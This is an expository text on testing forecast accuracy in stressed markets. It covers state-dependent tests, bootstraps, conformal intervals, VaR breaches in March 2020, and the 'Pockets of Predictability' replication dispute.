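Suppose a predictor works only when economic growth is low, which is half the time. A model that always uses it leads a rival model by 1 in low-growth months and trails by 1 in the others. Its average lead is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares average performance, can't detect the difference between the two states. If the states alternate often, the fluctuation test misses it too, because each of its windows averages over both.

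Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, designed a test for this case. They model the loss difference as

$$d_{t+1} = \mu + \theta\,\mathbf{1}\{S_t \ge \gamma\} + u_{t+1}$$

where $S_t$ is an observed variable such as economic growth or the VIX, and $\gamma$ is an unknown threshold. The null hypothesis is $\mu = \theta = 0$, meaning no lead on either side of the threshold. The evaluator calculates a Wald statistic, which measures how far the two estimates are from zero, for every threshold between the 15th and 85th percentiles of $S_t$, and keeps the largest. Critical values come from simulation, because the usual tables don't allow for the search.

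In monthly forecasts of American share returns from 1966 to 2011, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates didn't improve accuracy on average, but it did beat the benchmark when economic growth was low. Neither the Giacomini–White test of average accuracy nor the fluctuation test detected this.

A constant lead also violates the null, so rejecting the null doesn't prove that the lead depends on the state. Odendahl and colleagues suggest comparing each model's average loss on the two sides of the threshold, which also shows whether one model improved or the other got worse.

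The test has two weaknesses for daily data on crises. The percentile limits rule out a threshold that isolates the most turbulent 5% or 10% of days. The suggested adjustment for serial correlation covers only about nine days in a sample of 1,764, much less than a crisis that lasts for weeks.

### Many assets on the same dates

Deep and colleagues compared their full model with HAR on 115 shares. For forecasts five days ahead, treating every stock-day as independent gives a test statistic of 24.0. When they first average the loss differences across shares on each date, the statistic falls to 3.87.

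The first figure is 6.2 times the second, so the pooled test behaves as if it had 38 times as many independent observations. A correlation of about 0.33 between the loss differences of two shares on the same date would be enough to explain this, since $1 + 114 \times 0.33$ is about 38. The 115 shares would then provide about as much information as three independent ones.

Even 3.87 may be too high, because the study's standard error at this horizon does not account for correlation between consecutive weekly forecast dates. The forecasts also start in mid-2013, so the roughly 650 dates include the COVID crash but not the 2008 crisis.

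Averaging across assets can hide real differences. B may be better for utilities and worse for solar companies, yet have an overall lead of zero. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2022) therefore offers one test of whether the forecasters perform equally well on average and another of whether they do so in every group. Both tests allow for common shocks. The evaluator has to choose the groups beforehand, because someone who sorts assets by their loss differences will always find groups that differ.

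### Resampling the calendar

A block bootstrap estimates the standard error without a formula for the dependence. The evaluator draws stretches of consecutive dates at random, with replacement, and joins them into a new calendar as long as the original. Every asset's losses and the regime label stay attached to their date, which preserves the correlation between assets. The evaluator then recalculates the difference between B's leads in stress and calm, and repeats the whole procedure thousands of times. The standard deviation of these differences estimates the standard error.

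Brini compares models on each asset using a block bootstrap with 22-day blocks and 10,000 repetitions. With a sample of 1,764 days, each resample contains about 80 blocks. Any given crash day is missing from more than a third of the resamples and appears at least twice in about a quarter. The bootstrap therefore shows how much the result depends on one crash.

Resampling in blocks of 22 days would cut a 104-day stress period into about five pieces and treat them as nearly independent. Blocks of 104 days would keep the period whole, but only 17 of them fit into the sample. Resampling whole episodes doesn't help much either when there are only three, because a ninth of the resamples would contain the same crisis three times.

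A simpler check shows that three episodes can prove little. It assumes that A and B are equally good and that each episode's average lead is equally likely to be positive or negative, then flips the signs in every possible way to see how extreme the actual result is. Three episodes allow only eight sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 25%. A p-value below 5% requires at least six episodes, and with exactly six, the same forecaster must lead in all of them (2/64 = 3.1%).

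### Persistent differences and noisy outcomes

Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the Diebold–Mariano test first loses power when loss differences are very persistent. Beyond a certain point, it can no longer distinguish a true null from a false one and often rejects both.

Naive benchmarks can make differences in accuracy harder to detect because their errors can be persistent. Coroneo and Iacone compare a simple model of euro area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%. The constant forecast is worse at short horizons, but its errors are so persistent that the test can't reject equal accuracy. A forecaster may therefore find it harder to show a statistically significant improvement over a poor benchmark than over a good one. A constant volatility forecast could cause a similar problem in a crisis, because it would stay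 too low for weeks.

Larger critical values reduce false rejections when the loss differences are moderately persistent. If the evaluator estimates the variance from the $m$ slowest cycles in the loss differences, the statistic follows a t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. With four cycles, the critical value is 2.31 instead of 1.96. When persistence is very strong, the test still produces many false rejections. Coroneo and Iacone suggest using a unit root test, which checks for extreme persistence, to warn of this problem.

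Volatility forecasts are also harder to test because the volatility they are scored against is itself an estimate. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, prove which loss functions give the same expected difference in loss between two forecasts whether the outcome is exact or a noisy, unbiased measurement. QLIKE and squared error on the variance qualify, but absolute error doesn't.

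Suppose the true variance is 1 and the evaluator measures it by the squared daily return, with normal shocks. The correct forecast has an average absolute error of 0.97, while a forecast of 0.5 has an average of 0.86 and so appears better. More data would make this wrong ranking more statistically significant. Under squared error, the correct forecast ranks first, with an average of 2.00 against 2.25.

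More precise measurements also give a test more power. In a comparison of two fixed variance forecasts, one day of 78 five-minute returns is as informative as 78 daily returns if volatility is constant during the day. This reduces the noise within each episode but doesn't add episodes.

### Many models, regimes and windows

At each horizon, Brini compares every model with 16 others on 50 assets, which makes 800 tests per model. Even if all models were equally good, about 40 of those tests would be significant at the 5% level. Brini also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Before the correction, Log-HAR won 27.4% of its comparisons at the 22-day horizon and Tiny Time Mixers won 23.4%, but after it they tied.

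Brini also calculates a Model Confidence Set for each asset, which includes every model that can't be statistically distinguished from the best. For one-day-ahead forecasts, the set includes HAR-J for 46 of the 50 assets, although HAR-J's loss is on average 18% higher than Log-HAR's. Being in the set is weak evidence that a model is good, especially when losses are noisy.

Searches over regimes are harder to detect, because an author may report only one of the comparisons tried. Three VIX thresholds, four date windows, two loss functions and three horizons give 72 possible comparisons. If these were independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 97%. They overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

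The block bootstrap can correct for this as well. In each resample, the evaluator calculates all 72 statistics, subtracts each one's original value, and records the largest absolute difference. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the critical value for the best result in the search. This threshold accounts for the overlap only if the evaluator includes every comparison that anyone tried.

### What to report

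A useful report gives the number of stress episodes next to the number of days, the rule that separates episodes, and the result for each one. It should also show what happens when each episode is left out. In this invented record, B's average lead is 5:

| Episode | B's lead | Average lead without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 2 | −1 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 6.0 |
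| 6 | 25 | 1.0 |

Without the sixth episode, the lead falls by 80%, but t barely changes (1.2 with it and 1.4 without it). A reader who saw only the test statistics would miss how much the estimate depends on a single crisis.

The evaluator should report the main test, the loss function and the block length, and when they chose each one. If they chose any of these after seeing the losses, the result can still be worth reporting, but as a hypothesis to test on the next crisis.

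Finally, a confidence interval shows the range of average leads consistent with the data. With 13 equally weighted episodes, an average lead of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval runs from −1 to 11. With three episodes, it runs from −20 to 30, which includes a large advantage for either forecaster. "No significant difference" therefore doesn't mean the two are equally good. If B's true lead were 5, an evaluator would need about 34 independent episodes for an 80% chance of a significant result.

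## Checking forecast intervals and loss limits in stress

A forecaster who predicts a daily return near zero can't avoid large errors in a crisis, but she can still be right about how large they may be. She can give an interval, such as a 95% chance that tomorrow's return will be between −2% and +2%. If volatility triples, her errors triple, but if she widens the interval to ±6%, the return still falls outside it only about one day in 20. If she doesn't widen it, she misleads anyone who relies on it.

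### Coverage, width and the interval score

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, to be compared with the share promised. It is easy to game, because a forecaster who gives an interval of ±100% on 19 days and an absurdly narrow one on the twentieth also has 95% coverage. Width therefore matters as well. The interval score combines the two:

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}$$

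Here $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the interval, $y$ is the outcome and $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, $2/\alpha$ is 40, so if the return is −5%, an interval of ±2% scores 4 + 40 × 3 = 124 and an interval of ±6% scores 12. The score is proper, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the true 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

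The table assumes normal returns with a mean of zero.

| True volatility | Interval | Coverage | Width | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ±1.96% | 95% | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 1% | ±5.88% | 100% | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 3% | ±1.96% | 49% | 3.9 | 41.0 |
| 3% | ±5.88% | 95% | 11.8 | 14.0 |

When volatility is 3%, a forecaster who keeps her calm-market interval gets a score almost three times as bad as one who widens it correctly. But even the correct interval's score is three times as bad in stress as in calm, so a fair evaluation compares her score with a benchmark's on the same days.

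### How good overall coverage hides bad coverage in stress

Suppose a forecaster promises 90% coverage and delivers it on calm days, but only 76% on stress days. If 156 of 3,520 days are stress days, overall coverage is

$$\frac{156}{3520}\times 0.76 + \frac{3364}{3520}\times 0.90 = 0.894$$

A coverage shortfall of 14 percentage points on stress days lowers overall coverage by only 0.6 points. If coverage on the other days is 90.7%, overall coverage is back at 90.0%. Even if the forecaster missed on every stress day, overall coverage would be 86%.

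These numbers are close to what Han and Lin found. They forecast the next day's price range (the logarithm of the day's high divided by its low) for 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 large American stocks from 2012 to 2025. Their intervals were meant to contain the actual range 90% of the time, and they assigned each day to a regime based on the previous day's VIX close. Widths and scores are in hundredths of a log unit, roughly percentage points.

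| Previous VIX close | Days | Coverage, funds | Width, funds | Score, funds | Coverage, shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 2,634 | 91.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 91.1% |
| 20 to 30 | 730 | 87.5% | 2.2 | 3.7 | 88.9% |
| 30 or above | 156 | 75.8% | 2.6 | 8.7 | 77.6% |
| All days | 3,520 | 90.0% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 90.0% |

The intervals widened in stress, but not nearly enough. For the funds, coverage was 15 points lower on high-VIX days than on other days, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 28 points from a block bootstrap. For the shares, the gap was 13 points (3 to 24). The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The shares don't independently confirm it, because they went through the same crises as the funds.

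### Conformal prediction, step by step

Han and Lin's intervals come from conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from past forecast errors instead of an assumed distribution. The basic version has four steps:

1. Fit a forecasting model on one part of the data.
2. Use it to forecast $m$ later days, and record the absolute size of each error.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank $k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
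4. Add this error to each new forecast and subtract it from the forecast to get the ends of the interval.

With 250 past errors and a 90% target, $k$ is 226, so the cutoff is the 25th largest error. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 251 places in the ranking, it is no larger than the cutoff with probability 226/251, or 90.04%. This holds for any forecasting model, though a bad model will have wide intervals.

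The condition, called exchangeability, means that the order of the days carries no information. Volatility clustering violates it, so in the first week of a crisis each new error is likely to be among the largest of the past year.

In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version for such data. Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, give the update as

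$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is one after a miss and zero otherwise. The method uses $\alpha_t$ in place of $\alpha$ when it picks the cutoff. Han and Lin set $\gamma$ to 0.005, so with a 10% target each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.0005.

Adding up the updates over $T$ days shows what the method guarantees:

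$$\text{share of misses} = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

Han and Lin keep $\alpha_t$ between 0.1% and 30%. Unless $\alpha_t$ reaches one of these limits, overall coverage after 3,520 days must be between 89.4% and 91.1%, however poor the forecasts are. Overall coverage near 90% is therefore almost no evidence that the forecasts are good.

### Why a memory of recent errors fails when stress returns

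The intervals in the table use only the latest 250 errors, about a year's worth. After a calm year, none of them comes from a crisis. The cutoff is the 25th largest error, so it doesn't fully adjust until 25 crisis-sized errors have arrived. The adaptive update speeds this up. After 12 misses in a row, $\alpha_t$ has fallen to 4.6% and the cutoff is the 11th largest error, which by then is crisis-sized. But the 156 stress days came in 13 episodes, an average of 12 days each, so the typical episode is over by the time the intervals have adjusted. With the adaptive update switched off, coverage on high-VIX days was only 69.9% for the funds and 72.7% for the shares.

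To address this, Han and Lin split the same 250 places evenly between the latest errors and random samples of older errors, which are stored separately for each VIX regime. On a stress day, the method uses the latest 125 errors and 48 older errors from earlier stress days. When stress returned, the median age of those older errors was more than 11 years.

The table shows the results for high-VIX days.

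| Errors used | Coverage, funds | Width | Score | Coverage, shares | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 250 | 75.8% | 2.6 | 8.7 | 77.6% | 3.7 | 10.6 |
| Latest 125 and 48 older ones from any regime | 77.1% | 2.7 | 8.6 | 79.2% | 3.9 | 10.3 |
| Latest 125 and 48 older ones from stress | 84.8% | 3.5 | 7.4 | 86.2% | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Latest 125 and all older ones from stress | 90.1% | 4.2 | 6.9 | 90.9% | 5.7 | 8.8 |
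| Latest 250, weighted by VIX regime and age | 90.1% | 4.3 | 6.4 | 90.2% | 5.7 | 8.5 |

Keeping 48 old stress errors raises coverage by about nine percentage points and makes the intervals about 30% wider. Scores are lower, which shows that the better coverage outweighs the extra width. Keeping older errors regardless of regime hardly helps, so the improvement doesn't come from age alone.

The weighted version complicates this explanation. It uses only the latest 250 errors, but on high-VIX days it gives errors from low-VIX days only 14% of the weight of equally old errors from high-VIX days. This weighting reached the 90% target. Part of the gain comes from a side effect, as the smaller total weight also raises the cutoff. A version without this side effect still covered 86.7% and 87.4%, with lower scores than the split memory. The differences between the weighted version and the split memory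 are not statistically significant, but much of the shortfall seems to come from treating calm and stressed errors alike, and less from losing the old ones.

The history is consistent with that. Of the 13 times that stress began, 12 followed an earlier episode, and in only three of those did the latest 250 errors no longer include any from stress. The split memory's advantage in score was largest on those three dates, but three days are too few to establish much. The advantage was also larger in the first five stress days of an episode than later, as expected if the latest 250 errors gradually come to include more from stress. Over whole episodes, the split memory scored better than the latest 250 errors in 10 of 13 for the funds and nine for the shares. If each episode were a coin toss, results at least this lopsided in either direction would occur 9% of the time for the funds and 27% for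 the shares.

All these versions measure errors in absolute terms. A common alternative, which Cuonzo and Deliu describe, divides each error by a forecast of its typical size. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6 points when the forecast range is 1%. If errors grow in proportion, a forecast range of 4% needs a cutoff of 2.4 points. An absolute cutoff would rise only after new misses, whereas a cutoff set at 60% of the forecast range rises as soon as the forecast does. The relative cutoff wouldn't help on the first day of a crisis, when the forecast is too low.

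### Intervals for shares and gold in early 2020

Aich, Aich and Jain (2025), in *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)*, compared ten methods of forecasting 95% intervals on 13 series of returns. Their own method estimates the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with decision trees, then widens the interval if the last 60 errors show that it is too narrow. The table covers the 55 days in their data from February to April 2020, a window chosen in hindsight. RiskMetrics, a simple relative of GARCH, always gives the latest squared return a weight of 6%. Historical simulation uses the percentiles of the last 252 returns.

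| Method | S&P 500 coverage | Width | Score | Gold coverage | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | 94.5% | 13.6 | 19.3 | 70.9% | 4.7 | 19.3 |
| RiskMetrics | 85.5% | 12.7 | 26.3 | 85.5% | 6.5 | 13.4 |
| TCP | 80.0% | 11.9 | 29.0 | 87.3% | 6.8 | 13.8 |
| Adaptive conformal | 90.9% | 14.5 | 23.8 | 90.9% | 8.0 | 11.9 |
| Historical simulation | 65.5% | 5.9 | 59.3 | 69.1% | 4.0 | 20.0 |

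GARCH was the best of these methods for the S&P 500 and nearly the worst for gold. The weights it fitted to gold's history probably gave recent moves too little influence, since RiskMetrics, which uses a fixed weight, had much wider intervals. GARCH covered 92.9% of gold returns over the full sample of 1,448 days, so full-sample coverage largely hides the size of this failure.

Small differences in the table mean little, because even a perfect 95% interval would have about a 6% chance of missing six or more times on 55 independent days. Gold's 16 misses under GARCH are far more than chance would be likely to produce.

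Full-sample coverage was also a poor guide to interval quality. For the S&P 500, TCP covered 95.2% of returns and GARCH covered 95.0%, but TCP's intervals were 13% wider and its score was 16% worse. Aich and colleagues compared TCP's scores with those of four volatility-based methods, including GARCH, on all 13 series. The volatility-based method scored significantly better in 42 of the 52 comparisons, and TCP did so in none.

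### Loss limits and the breaches of March 2020

Banks care most about the lower end of the interval. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, usually 1%. If returns are normal with zero mean and 1% volatility, the 1% VaR is 2.33% of the portfolio's value. A day with a larger loss is called a breach or an exception.

Good interval coverage doesn't guarantee a good loss limit, because the misses may be mostly on one side. Over Aich and colleagues' full sample, GARCH's 95% interval missed 73 S&P 500 returns, close to the expected 72. But 56 of those were losses, when about 36 were expected. Filtered historical simulation, which scales past shocks by the GARCH volatility forecast, missed 77 returns, 36 of them losses.

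Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 VaR breaches at nine of the largest banks in the United States in the first quarter of 2020. That is 6.3 per bank, about ten times the 0.6 expected in 62 trading days. Credit trading contributed to 50 of the breaches and shares to only 20, so looking only at the stock market would miss most of the problem. Banks calculate breaches as if they had left the previous day's portfolio unchanged, but when new trades are included, the largest banks made money on trading in March.

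Breaches are expensive because they raise capital requirements. American rules multiply the sum of a bank's VaR and a second VaR, calculated from a past crisis, by a factor that rises with the number of breaches in the last 250 days. The factor is 3 for up to four breaches, 3.5 for six and 4 for ten or more. Without intervention, the breaches would have raised requirements by about $3.3 billion when regulators wanted banks to keep lending.

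Regulators first capped the factor at its level from the end of 2019, then excluded every breach from 6 to 27 March 2020. Elsewhere, the ECB (2020), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, lowered a separate multiplier to offset the increase. In Britain, *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020), from the Bank of England's supervisory arm, the PRA, let banks offset the increase against capital held for risks outside their VaR models. The PRA withdrew this relief from 30 September 2020.

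The American regulators argued that the market, not the banks' models, caused the breaches. As evidence, Abboud and colleagues tested simple models on an equal mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. A GARCH model updated daily had six breaches in the quarter, about as many as the average bank. With parameters from 2019 and week-old data, it had 11, so slow updating can nearly double the count.

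The comparison only partly supports the regulators' view. It suggests a standard model would have done no better, but six breaches in 62 days is a bad result for GARCH too. Abboud and colleagues also note that banks have an incentive to set VaR cautiously, which may have kept their breach counts down and hidden the fact that their models reacted more slowly. Excluding the March breaches may have been sensible for capital rules, but a record without them can't show how a VaR model performs in stress.

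New international rules should make such interventions less necessary, because the basic requirement is always calculated from stressed conditions. But breaches will still raise the multiplier, according to the Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021).

### Testing the number and timing of breaches

The standard test of the number of breaches, which Paul Kupiec published in 1995, compares the promised breach rate $p$ with the observed rate of $x$ breaches in $N$ days:

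$$LR = -2\ln\frac{(1-p)^{N-x}\,p^x}{(1-x/N)^{N-x}\,(x/N)^x}$$

A test statistic above 3.84 rejects the stated breach rate at the 5% level. Six breaches of a 1% VaR in 62 days give a statistic of 17.0, a clear rejection. If the same six are the only breaches in 250 days, the statistic is 3.6 and the test doesn't reject, so choosing the period in hindsight can change the result.

The 3.84 threshold is unreliable in short samples. In *Backtesting VaR under the COVID-19 sudden changes in volatility*, Castillo, León and Ñíguez instead simulated 9,999 series of 81 days with the stated breach rate and checked how often they looked as bad as the real record. They tested a model related to GARCH on 17 stock indices from February to May 2020. A 1% VaR should have averaged 0.8 breaches per index but averaged 4.1, and the test rejected it at the 5% level for 15 indices. Letting the model's volatility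 shift upward from the start of 2020 cut the average to 2.9 and the rejections to 12. This improvement overstates how well the model would have done at the time, since few forecasters in early February 2020 would have thought to add such a shift.

The timing of breaches matters too. If a one-day VaR is right, each day has the same 1% chance of a breach whatever happened before, even when volatility clusters. Runs of breaches therefore show that the VaR reacts too slowly. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares how often breaches follow a breach with how often they follow a day without one. Its threshold is also 3.84, and the sum of the two statistics has a threshold of 5.99.

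| Six breaches in 250 days | Number | Timing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks apart | 3.6 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Three pairs of consecutive days | 3.6 | 15.9 | 19.5 |
| Every other day for two weeks | 3.6 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

The timing test does not detect a pattern of breaches on every other day because it looks back only one day. Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli's dynamic-quantile test looks back further, checking whether breaches in the last four days, or the level of the VaR itself, help predict a breach. Aich and colleagues built a separate conformal limit for losses only. Its number of breaches was acceptable on all 13 series when they tested it against the rate the limit could actually achieve, but the limit passed the dynamic-quantile test on only two.

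None of these tests accounts for several banks breaching their loss limits in the same few weeks, so the 57 breaches of early 2020 are much weaker evidence than 57 independent breaches would be.

### A table for any interval forecaster

The table below can be built from just the daily intervals, the outcomes and the previous day's VIX. A GARCH interval with the same target can serve as the benchmark. Over 156 stress days, a 1% VaR should have only 1.6 breaches, so it helps to also test a 5% VaR, which should have about eight.

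If coverage falls in stress but the intervals hardly widen, they react too slowly. If coverage is right but the score is worse than the benchmark's, the intervals are probably wide on the wrong days. If most misses fall below the interval, the loss limit is too low even when overall coverage looks fine.

| Previous VIX close | Days | Episodes | Coverage | Misses below | Misses above | Average width | Average score | Benchmark's score |
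|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | | | | | | | | |
| 20 to 30 | | | | | | | | |
| 30 or above | | | | | | | | |
| All days | | | | | | | | |

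## Judging claims that markets are more predictable in stress

Forecast errors grow in a crisis, yet many studies find that stock returns are most predictable in bad times. Both can be true, as the coin example showed, because predictability is the fraction of the variation in returns that a forecast explains, and that fraction can rise even as the errors get larger. But some of these claims rely on regime labels that weren't available at the time, or on gains too large to be plausible.

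### When R-squared rises with volatility

Let the expected return $\mu_t$ vary around its long-run average, and let the unpredictable shocks have variance $\sigma^2$. If the benchmark always forecasts the long-run average, the best possible forecast has

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu_t)}{\text{Var}(\mu_t) + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose volatility doubles from 1% to 2% a day. R-squared can then fall, stay the same or rise:

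| | Volatility of shocks | Standard deviation of expected returns | RMSE of the best forecast | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Stress, expected returns vary as before | 2% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Stress, they vary twice as much | 2% | 0.2% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Stress, they vary three times as much | 2% | 0.3% | 2% | 2.2% |

R-squared rises only if the variation in expected returns grows by a larger factor than volatility does. The RMSE doubles either way.

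For a real forecaster, the average squared gap between her forecast and $\mu_t$ is subtracted from the numerator of R-squared. In the last row, a typical gap of 0.2 points would lower R-squared from 2.2% to 1.2%. Her R-squared can therefore fall in a crisis even though the market has become more predictable.

### Return forecasts in recessions

In 2010 David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou averaged the forecasts of many single-predictor regressions and found that the average beat the historical mean return mostly when the economy was weak. A year later Sam Henkel, Spencer Martin and Federico Nardari reported that common predictors, such as the dividend yield, forecast returns in recessions but hardly at all in expansions.

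*The Aligned Economic Index & the State-Switching Model* (Aarab, 2019) tested monthly forecasts of S&P 500 returns from 1980 to 2017. One is a combination forecast like that of Rapach and colleagues. Another uses an index of 16 predictors that gives the most weight to those that have most closely tracked the next month's return. In the state-switching versions, the regression coefficients change if the yield curve was flat or inverted (ten-year government bonds yielding no more than three-month bills) at any time in the previous nine months. The table shows out-of-sample R-squared relative to the historical mean.

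| Forecast | All months | Expansions | Recessions | After a flat or inverted yield curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | 1.18% | 0.77% | 2.38% | 0.80% |
| Index | 2.60% | 1.45% | 5.99% | −7.86% |
| Combination, switching | 2.64% | 2.19% | 3.95% | 6.36% |
| Index, switching | 4.12% | 1.71% | 11.21% | 1.68% |

These figures also show how much errors rose in recessions. The R-squared for all months is an average of the figures for expansions and recessions, weighted by each regime's share of the benchmark's squared error. Every row implies that recessions account for about 25% of that error. About one month in eight was in a recession, so the benchmark's RMSE must have been about 1.5 times as high in recessions as in expansions. The index's RMSE was still about 50% higher in recessions, even though its R-squared was four times as high.

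Part of the gain in recessions may come from pessimism. Suppose returns in recessions average −1% a month with a standard deviation of 6%, and the historical mean is +0.5%. Someone who always forecasts zero has a mean squared error of 37, against 38.25 for the benchmark, for an R-squared of 3.3% without any ability to time the market. In expansions the same forecast would do worse than the benchmark. One of Aarab's other forecasts, based on the main common movement of the 16 predictors, shows this pattern, with an R-squared of 5.24% in recessions and −1.36% in expansions. The forecasts in the table beat the benchmark in both recessions and expansions, so pessimism alone can't explain their gains.

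The results depend heavily on which label defines stress. Without switching, the index does well in recessions but very badly after the yield curve inverts, which usually happens shortly before a recession. An investor can observe the yield curve at the time, but not the official recession dates. The test period also contains only five recessions, so even a forecaster that beat the benchmark in all five would get a p-value of 2/32, or about 6%, on the sign-flipping test.

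### Risk premia, slow beliefs and analysts

One explanation for these results is that investors demand more compensation for holding shares when their jobs and businesses are at risk. If this risk premium moves a lot in recessions and little in expansions, predictors that track it will work better in recessions. In that case, the higher expected return compensates investors for risk, so competition won't remove it.

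Investors may also be slow to update their beliefs. If they take several months to raise their forecasts after the economy improves, share prices will rise over those months too, and someone who follows the economic data can predict part of the rise. In a 2017 model by Julien Cujean and Michael Hasler, investors use different forecasting models and disagree most in bad times, and this disagreement makes returns react to old news.

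Surveys can help separate these explanations. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024), in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, found that when their model forecast high returns, economic growth tended to be higher than professional forecasters had predicted, and unemployment tended to be lower. Changing risk premia alone would give little reason for return forecasts to line up with professionals' mistakes about the economy. The finding therefore supports slow updating, although risk premia may change at the same time.

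Stock analysts' earnings forecasts can also become less accurate in absolute terms while improving relative to uncertainty. In *Is Sell-Side Research More Valuable in Bad Times?* (2018), Roger Loh and René Stulz found that analysts' errors per unit of uncertainty fell in bad times, and that share prices reacted more to their revisions. For example, if the typical error on a company's earnings per share rises from 10 to 16 cents while uncertainty about those earnings doubles from 20 to 40 cents, the error grows by 60% but falls from 0.5 to 0.4 relative to uncertainty. The analyst has done better at a harder task, but an investor who needs the earnings figure still faces a larger error.

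Both numbers are worth reporting, because the relative error depends on how uncertainty is measured, and a measure that rises too much in a crisis will make the analysts look more accurate than they are. Larger price reactions also need to be scaled by volatility, because prices move more on all news when volatility is high.

### The "Pockets of Predictability" dispute

Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023) argued in *Pockets of Predictability* that American share returns are unpredictable most of the time but predictable in short spells, which investors could identify as they happened. These spells need not be crises, but the dispute that followed shows how a regime label can create apparent predictability.

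The method has two steps. The first forecasts the next return from one predictor, such as the Treasury bill rate, using a regression on roughly the last two and a half years that gives recent days more weight. The second compares this forecast $\hat r_t$ with the historical mean $\bar r_t$:

$$SED_t = (r_t - \bar r_t)^2 - (r_t - \hat r_t)^2$$

A positive value means the model did better that day. If a weighted average of these values over about a year is positive, the market is in a pocket.

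In *Pockets of Predictability*, a replication that the *Journal of Finance* also accepted, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024) found that the code did not match the article's description. The average was supposed to use only earlier days, but the code also used later ones, so the label for a given day depended on how well the model forecast that day and the following months.

The way pockets are labelled can make a worthless forecast look useful. Suppose returns are pure noise with a volatility of 1%, the benchmark forecasts zero, and the model forecasts +0.1% or −0.1% at random. The model's true R-squared is −1%. If the label comes from a simple average over 252 days centred on each day, about 21% of days will fall in a pocket, and on those days the model will appear to have an R-squared of about +0.7%. If the label uses only earlier days, R-squared inside the pockets is −1%, the true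 value.

Farmer and colleagues acknowledged that they had mistakenly compiled an old two-sided function under a name that suggested it was one-sided. They pointed out that the return forecasts had used only past data, so the error affected only the classification of pockets. With the correct code, many more pockets appeared, some only a day long, and the evidence of predictability for the whole market became much weaker or disappeared. Many of the results for portfolios based on company size and value still held.

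Cakici and colleagues concluded that the error invalidates most of the original study's conclusions. The University of Bremen's *International Research with Bremen Participants Debunks Stock Market Myths* goes further and says the replication refutes the supposed regularity. The corrected results show that this method could not reliably find pockets in real time, but they can't show that pockets don't exist. Farmer and colleagues compare pockets with recessions, which economists also date afterwards. They admit the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that official recession dates come from economic data, while the two-sided pocket labels came partly from the same returns the model was forecasting.

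In their reply, they also changed the method. They capped extreme forecasts, shrank every forecast by at least two-thirds (so a raw forecast of 0.09% became 0.03% at most), simplified the average and required a pocket to last at least 21 trading days. With these changes, forecasts were again more accurate inside pockets than outside. Trading on the four individual predictors earned an alpha, the return not explained by market exposure, of 2.7% to 5.5% a year before costs.

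Even inside the pockets, returns were only slightly predictable. A regression of daily returns on the dividend-price ratio had an adjusted R-squared of 0.099% inside the pockets and −0.006% outside them. When the Treasury bill rate was the predictor, returns seemed more predictable outside the pockets.

In *The Devil in the Details*, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) then tested whether the revised method's results depended on its settings. They identified nine choices, such as how far to shrink the forecasts, and combined the options into 19,440 variants. Most variants did not beat the historical mean at the 5% significance level. The table shows how changing a single choice affected one trading strategy based on a combination of the four predictors.

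| Change to the revised method | Alpha per year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.51% |
| No minimum length for a pocket | about 4.2% |
| No cap on extreme forecasts | below 3.0% |
| Allow for a time trend when classifying pockets | 1.65% |
| Shrink forecasts towards the historical mean instead of zero | 1.05% |

The share of failed variants is not the probability that the claim is false, because the variants overlap and some combine choices that few researchers would make together. The variants that change only one choice are stronger evidence against the claim. The original article allowed for a time trend, and Farmer and colleagues described dropping it as unimportant. An earlier draft of their reply shrank forecasts towards the historical mean. Their robustness checks varied the window lengths and the amount of shrinkage, but not these two choices.

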